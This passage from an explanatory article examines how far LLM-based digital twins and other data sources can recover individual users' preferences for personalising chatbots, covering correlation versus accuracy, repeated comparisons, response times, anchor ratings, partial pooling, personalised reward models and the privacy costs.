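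The detailed information helped more with the correlation, though 0.197 is still low. If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins correctly identify which of two randomly chosen people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The correlation with no personal information is above zero because some people saw different versions of a question.)

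The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave without any personal information. Aouad and colleagues tested their sign estimator on similar twins, so real users may disagree more than the twins in that test did.

Changing the language model or its settings raised the correlation to 0.232 at best, and building the twins on Centaur made them worse. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views, so the average accuracy overstates how well they represent these groups.

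Peng and colleagues checked whether the background answers contained too little information. They trained a standard statistical model on the same answers, plus up to 650 other people's responses to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no responses to the new question, did as well as this model trained on about 180 people's responses. The low correlation is therefore partly due to the limits of the background data, and probably also to noise in individual answers.

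### Accurate for everyone, informative about no one

A small example shows how predictions can be accurate without distinguishing between people. Three people rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and we predict the group's average for everyone:

| Statement | Dev | Ella | Finn | Prediction for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tap water is important | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
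| I enjoy waiting in queues | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| I like big parties | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| I check reviews before buying | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | **0.92** | **0.88** | **0.88** | |
| **Correlation across statements** | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.83** | |

No prediction is off by more than one point. The correlations down each column are high because everyone cares more about clean water than about queueing, and the predictions reflect this. But the prediction in each row is the same for all three people, so we can't use it to learn that Ella likes parties more than Dev does. A correlation across people is undefined when the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero.

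The reverse can also happen. If we predicted 5, 4 and 3 for the statement about tap water, we would be two points too low for everyone and the accuracy would fall to 0.67. But the correlation across people would be 1, because we would have them in the right order.

The Columbia study found something similar for a question about feeling a lack of control. Giving the twins people's full answers instead of just their demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.892 to 0.907.

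Accuracy is the measure to use when a company wants to know roughly how a typical customer will rate a product, but predicting which of a chatbot's users want short answers requires the correlation across people. Studies don't always report that correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study of twins got a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each person.

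### Where the 85% and 88% came from

Two earlier studies seemed much more encouraging, reporting that twins were 85% and 88% as accurate as the people themselves. Both figures are relative accuracy, the twin's accuracy divided by how accurately people reproduced their own answers about two weeks later.

The 88% comes from Toubia and colleagues, who created the data set of 500 questions that the Columbia twins use. It is their twins' accuracy, about 72%, divided by people's own consistency, about 82%. Dividing by consistency makes sense, because we shouldn't expect a twin to predict answers that people themselves change when asked again. But dividing raises every score, including the score for guessing. If people in the Columbia study were also 82% consistent, random answers would have a relative accuracy of 0.629 / 0.82 ≈ 77%.

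The 85% comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the researchers built a twin from each transcript. They tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and counted a prediction as right only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

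The study's November 2026 version uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. This makes it possible to calculate how far each method gets from that baseline towards people's own consistency:

| Prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
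| Twin with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Twins with only demographics had a relative accuracy of 76% but closed only 5% of the gap. Interviews made a real difference, and twins with both interviews and survey answers also matched their own person more often (73%) than they matched a generic simulation (64%). Twins with only demographics matched the generic simulation more often.

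### Other results from 2026

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the work of Toubia and colleagues with six other language models. Accuracy was again between 67.8% and 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions for each person were much higher, as they were for Dev, Ella and Finn.

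The twins' answers were also more sensible than people's. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did, depending on the model.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from adding personal information, in a larger set of experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling language models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made practically no difference to their predictions. The models already had the participant's earlier choices in the session, which may be more informative than their age.

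Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Using the posts didn't consistently give more accurate predictions than relying on general assumptions about how people answer. The models did best for people who scored near the middle of each trait, where a guess at the average is already close, and did poorly for people at the extremes. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now fairly old.

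Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report the best correlation across people in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 Germans from a household survey that asks each person hundreds of questions. On 183 questions held out from the twins, the best versions reached an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, such twins would correctly order two random people about 70% of the time.

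This is a large improvement on the Columbia result, but the tests differ in difficulty. Kinzinger and Hartmann took the background information and the test questions from the same survey, which covers related matters such as work, family and household equipment. The Columbia researchers often wrote new questions on subjects far from the background data. The two figures are also the best from 60 combinations of model and method. The German result shows that twins with closely related information can distinguish between people, but it doesn't show how well they would predict an unfamiliar choice.

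Park and colleagues' results have a similar limit. They removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interviews, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

### Predicting choices with money at stake

Park and colleagues also had people play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict how individuals would play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, while predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People were reasonably consistent when they played again two weeks later, with an error of 0.21, so the twins missed some stable differences between individuals.

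A person might describe herself as generous in an interview and then keep most of the money. If her twin shares it, the twin has predicted her choice badly but may still match how she sees herself. We can't tell from the error whether her choice or the twin's is closer to her values.

The studies of Centaur and digital twins test whether a model can predict what people will say or do, which is at most evidence of what they value. A perfect digital twin of the woman with the 30-minute limit would set the limit on Sunday and override it on Tuesday, but this would not show which decision she stands by.

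## What additional data can recover about individuals

In the earlier example, 70% of users valued the joke at +1 and 30% at −3, so its average utility was −0.2, yet it won 52.6% of comparisons. A chatbot developer whose reward model favours such a joke can't fix the problem by collecting one choice each from more users. Other kinds of data would help, but each requires its own assumptions.

### Repeated comparisons

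Asking people the same question twice shows how far they persistently disagree, but finding out which option has the higher average utility can take many more repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many. For each sampled person and task, they collect d independent choices between the same two options. Unlike the sign estimator, their methods don't require people's tastes to be symmetric around the average.

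One can estimate each person's utility difference from the log odds of their choices and then average the estimates, but many people pick the same option every time, which makes their log odds infinite. Capping the estimates at the largest possible difference keeps them finite but introduces a bias that shrinks only with the square root of d.

One of the better methods replaces the log odds with harmonic numbers, Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, where H₀ = 0. If someone picks the joke W times out of d, the estimate is

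(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β.

With β = 1, a user who picks the joke 6 times out of 8 gets H₆ − H₂ = 2.45 − 1.5 = 0.95. A user who never picks it gets −H₈ ≈ −2.7. With an unlimited number of users, the average estimate for the joke would be:

| Answers per person | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 |
| 3 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.05 |
| 7 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −0.01 |
| Unlimited | −0.20 |

This method therefore needs eight answers from each person to get the right sign, however many people take part.

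Let p be a person's chance of picking the joke. The chance of picking it k times in a row is pᵏ, so d answers per person reveal the population averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵈ. The developer wants the average utility, which is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)), and these averages don't determine it exactly. Two populations can match on all of them and still have average utilities of opposite signs. But the possible error shrinks exponentially as d increases.

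The number of repeats needed to rank options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ). Halving Δ adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas with the capped method it multiplies the number of repeats by about four. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can beat the logarithmic rate. They also describe a randomised method that asks most people once or twice and a few people many more times. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person per task.

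These results assume that β is known and the same for everyone, and that people don't just repeat an answer they remember giving. Repeats are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and even those may not have concerned the same task.

### Response times

If people can answer only once, the time they take may show how much they care. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it is strong enough to act on:

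1. The evidence starts at 0 and drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility between the two options.
2. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way.
3. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches b, and the second if it reaches −b.

The chance of picking the first option is 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. The average time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. Suppose b = 0.5 and an indifferent person takes 5 seconds on average:

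| Users | Utility of the joke | Share picking it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed population: 70% | +1 | 73% | 4.6 seconds |
| Mixed population: 30% | −3 | 5% | 3.0 seconds |
| Uniform population: everyone | +0.10 | 53% | 5.0 seconds |

The mixed and uniform populations produce the same overall share of choices, but their response times differ.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a formula for estimating the average utility difference from these times. Each choice gets a weight, which is positive or negative depending on the option picked. For quick answers, the size of the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the time taken. In this example, a choice made in 2 seconds has a weight of 3.0 and one made in 5 seconds has a weight of 0.3. The average of the signed weights converges to the true average utility difference, even if every user is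 anonymous and answers only once. The developer can estimate b from the fastest answers, because even someone with a strong preference takes a while to reach a distant threshold.

The researchers tested this on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They averaged preferences fitted to each person separately, then tried to recover that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, their estimate was about 4° from the average, while the standard fit levelled off at about 6.5°. This was an improvement, but the standard fit was already close. Because the average came from Bradley–Terry fits, the test doesn't show whether that model describes people correctly.

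The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, b, but a cautious user who feels strongly may take as long to choose as a hasty user who barely cares. When users compare chatbot answers, they may also spend most of the time reading. The researchers discuss adjustments for both problems, but their experiment used short questions about money, and standard collections of chatbot comparisons don't record response times.

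### Absolute ratings

Comparisons also can't show how widely opinions of an answer vary. Suppose the utility of each answer follows a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. The chance that the first answer wins is

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can't distinguish large differences with a wide spread from small differences with a narrow one.

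Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it excellent?" These questions act as fixed points, or anchors, on the utility scale. Call their thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares of people saying yes. Then

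s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Put "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1, and suppose people rate two reviews of a cover letter:

| Review | Acceptable | Excellent | z₁ | z₂ | Spread, s | Mean, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 40% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two reviews have the same mean rating, so a direct comparison would split 50/50. The ratings show that opinions of the blunt review are four times as spread out.

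As with star ratings, this works only if "excellent" means much the same to everyone. Otherwise, differences in strictness will look like differences of opinion. The spread of ratings also mixes disagreement between people with each person's own wavering, and only repeated ratings from the same people can separate the two.

Fang and colleagues generated their anchor ratings with an existing reward model or with language models used as judges, rather than collecting them from people. In one comparison, adding ratings from a language model raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 71.7% to 80.4%, but accuracy on another fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Some of the improvement may come from what the judge model had already learned about good answers, so these experiments are weak evidence about what human ratings would add.

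### Partial pooling

To personalise a chatbot, a developer has to estimate what each user wants, often from very few choices. Partial pooling combines the user's own record with the population average:

estimate = η × own record + (1 − η) × population average.

Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, show that the weight with the smallest average squared error is

η = τ² / (τ² + v).

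Here τ² is the variance of people's true values around the average, and v is the variance of the error in one person's record. A longer record has a smaller v, so it gets more weight.

Suppose users choose long answers 20% of the time on average, their individual rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and we have three choices from each person. If the rates follow a beta distribution, τ² is about 0.015 and v averages about 0.048, so η = 3/13 ≈ 0.23. Someone who chose the long answer all three times has an estimated rate of 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 38%.

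That caution is sensible for most people, who could have chosen three long answers by chance. It is bad for someone who really does prefer them:

| | Typical user | Unusual user |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of choosing long answers | 20% | 90% |
| Typical error using only their three choices | 23 points | 17 points |
| Typical error with partial pooling | 5 points | 54 points |

Fairall and Glinnan give the exact condition for partial pooling to help a particular person:

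(true value − population average)² < v × (1 + η) / (1 − η),

where v is now the error variance for that person. In this example, it helps everyone whose true rate is between about 5% and 56%. The unusual user would have to choose long answers seven times in a row before her estimate passed 50%.

The assumed shape of the population matters as much as its average. Suppose instead that 90% of users choose long answers 12% of the time and 10% choose them 92% of the time. The average is still 20%, but a user who chooses three long answers in a row is 98% likely to belong to the second group, and her estimated rate is 90%. A developer who wrongly assumes one broad cluster of users will therefore misjudge the minority, even with the right average.

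Marketing researchers routinely estimate individual tastes with hierarchical Bayesian models, which are a form of partial pooling. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared this approach with a general-purpose prediction model on records of yogurt purchases. The general-purpose model predicted better, especially for shoppers with 10 to 40 purchases. Liu and Zhang say this is the range where hierarchical Bayes most distorts estimates for atypical consumers. But the general-purpose model doesn't replace models of preference for interpreting choices or predicting behaviour under new conditions.

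Partial pooling can also correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. *PEBS* estimates each rater's baseline score and how much their score rises when the reward model's does. Across 1,394 people scoring chatbot answers from 0 to 100, using the same correction for everyone left a typical error of 25.5 points. A separate correction for each person reduced it to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, so most of the gain came from treating people separately. Demographics were a poor substitute for individual estimates, since only one of the six characteristics tested, gender, had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in people's baselines.

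The correction did not improve predictions of which answer a person would prefer, because raising or stretching all of someone's scores leaves their order unchanged.

### Personalised reward models

A personalised reward model can give the same answer different scores for different users. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on choices by real people. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted new choices by users in its training data. That data included 25 labelled comparisons per user for Chatbot Arena and 100 for Reddit summaries.

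| Model | Chatbot Arena | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| GPO (2023) | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe (2025) | 81.3% | 65.3% |
| MRM (2026) | 80.7% | 70.0% |
| PerSPL (2026) | 83.0% | 70.7% |

The best personalised model gained 2.7 percentage points on Chatbot Arena and 7.5 on Reddit summaries. For new users, who supplied only 12 comparisons each on Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.0%. Two other personalised models did far worse than the pooled model, but they used older and smaller language models, so their results are weak evidence about personalisation itself.

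PerSPL also trains on answers that nobody has rated. It predicts whether each user would like them, keeps the most confident predictions and treats them as extra labels. This can make better use of the existing choices, but it adds no new evidence about the user. If someone's few recorded choices are misleading, the extra labels may be wrong in the same way.

Models predict personal preferences less accurately when both answers are good. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer met criteria specific to the user and the other avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72–76% of cases, depending on the subject. But it had no information about the user, so this result mainly shows how accurately a model can choose using general ideas of a good answer. Human raters also found the answers that avoided the user's criteria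 slightly less helpful, so the pairs don't isolate personal taste perfectly. Models fine-tuned for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%, though the benchmark has only one question per user, which gives them little to learn from.

Better knowledge of a user may also save the user effort without producing better final answers. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, gave a chatbot a lasting record of each user's preferences and updated it from replies such as "thanks" or "redo". The chatbot completed about as many maths and coding tasks as a strong competing system, with less effort from users. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well such replies reveal what real people want.

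### Asking and intervening

All of these methods fail if two people with different wishes would leave the same record. Consider two women whose logs match in every respect, including how quickly they tapped. Each set a 30-minute limit on Sunday and overrode it on Tuesday. The first wishes the app had enforced the limit, while the second would like it removed.

The app has to decide whether to enforce the limit. Because the two women's records are identical, any rule based on those records treats both women alike, so it is wrong at least half the time for one of them, as with the coin toss over dessert. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves this for any passive archive, however long. Its example is a diarist who is considering joining a religious community. Two versions of the diarist could have written the same messages and reported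 the same feelings, yet differ in a preference about commitment that neither has expressed.

Unlike the dessert example, this one doesn't depend on a contrived planner, because both women are perfectly ordinary.

A direct question can distinguish the two women. Suppose the app asks, "Would you like us to enforce your limit?" and each woman has an 80% chance of giving the answer she would stand by. If the app follows her answer, the error rate is 20% for both women. Without the question, it is at least 50% for one of them.

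The 80% still depends on a normative assumption, because her answer is also behaviour and may not express a considered wish. But that assumption is usually easier to defend than one about what an hour of scrolling means.

An intervention can help if the two explanations predict different responses to it. For example, the app could make users wait two minutes before overriding a limit. Someone acting on a passing urge might give up, while someone with a good reason to stay online would probably wait. The designer has to assume that urges fade within two minutes, but can check that assumption by trying different delays and asking people about their decisions the next day.

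### When the extra data agree on the wrong answer

Suppose the commuter takes the river road purely out of habit. Every time the app asks, she taps the same answer within a second. After 230 trips, partial pooling gives the population average almost no weight, and a personalised model predicts her route perfectly. All of this points to a strong, stable preference for the river road, because every method assumes that consistent or rapid choices reflect what she wants.

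Most of these remedies recover stable individual preferences, or their average, by assuming a decision model without testing it. Comparing their results can expose some mistakes. If repeated answers and response times imply different average utilities for the same people, at least one assumption must be wrong. But the results could agree even if people were choosing out of habit. We might learn more by closing the river road for a week, especially if she stayed on the motorway afterwards and could explain why.

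Recovering individual preferences also reduces people's privacy. Response times and anchor ratings can improve estimates for a population without identifying anyone. To use repeated comparisons, the developer must link each person's answers, at least temporarily, and a personalised model needs a lasting record. *Data for IRL*, a forum post about the data needed to learn human values, points out that values change over time and between contexts. Keeping a personal model accurate could therefore mean tracking someone continuously and in many parts of her life. Alpay and Alpay note that a model trained on the unencrypted text may still reveal some of it, so encrypting the log wouldn't fully protect her.

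Asking a user directly why she overrode a time limit could require much less tracking, but her answer may be more sensitive than the log. A record of the override is fairly harmless, whereas her explanation might mention that she was lonely, ill or looking for another job.
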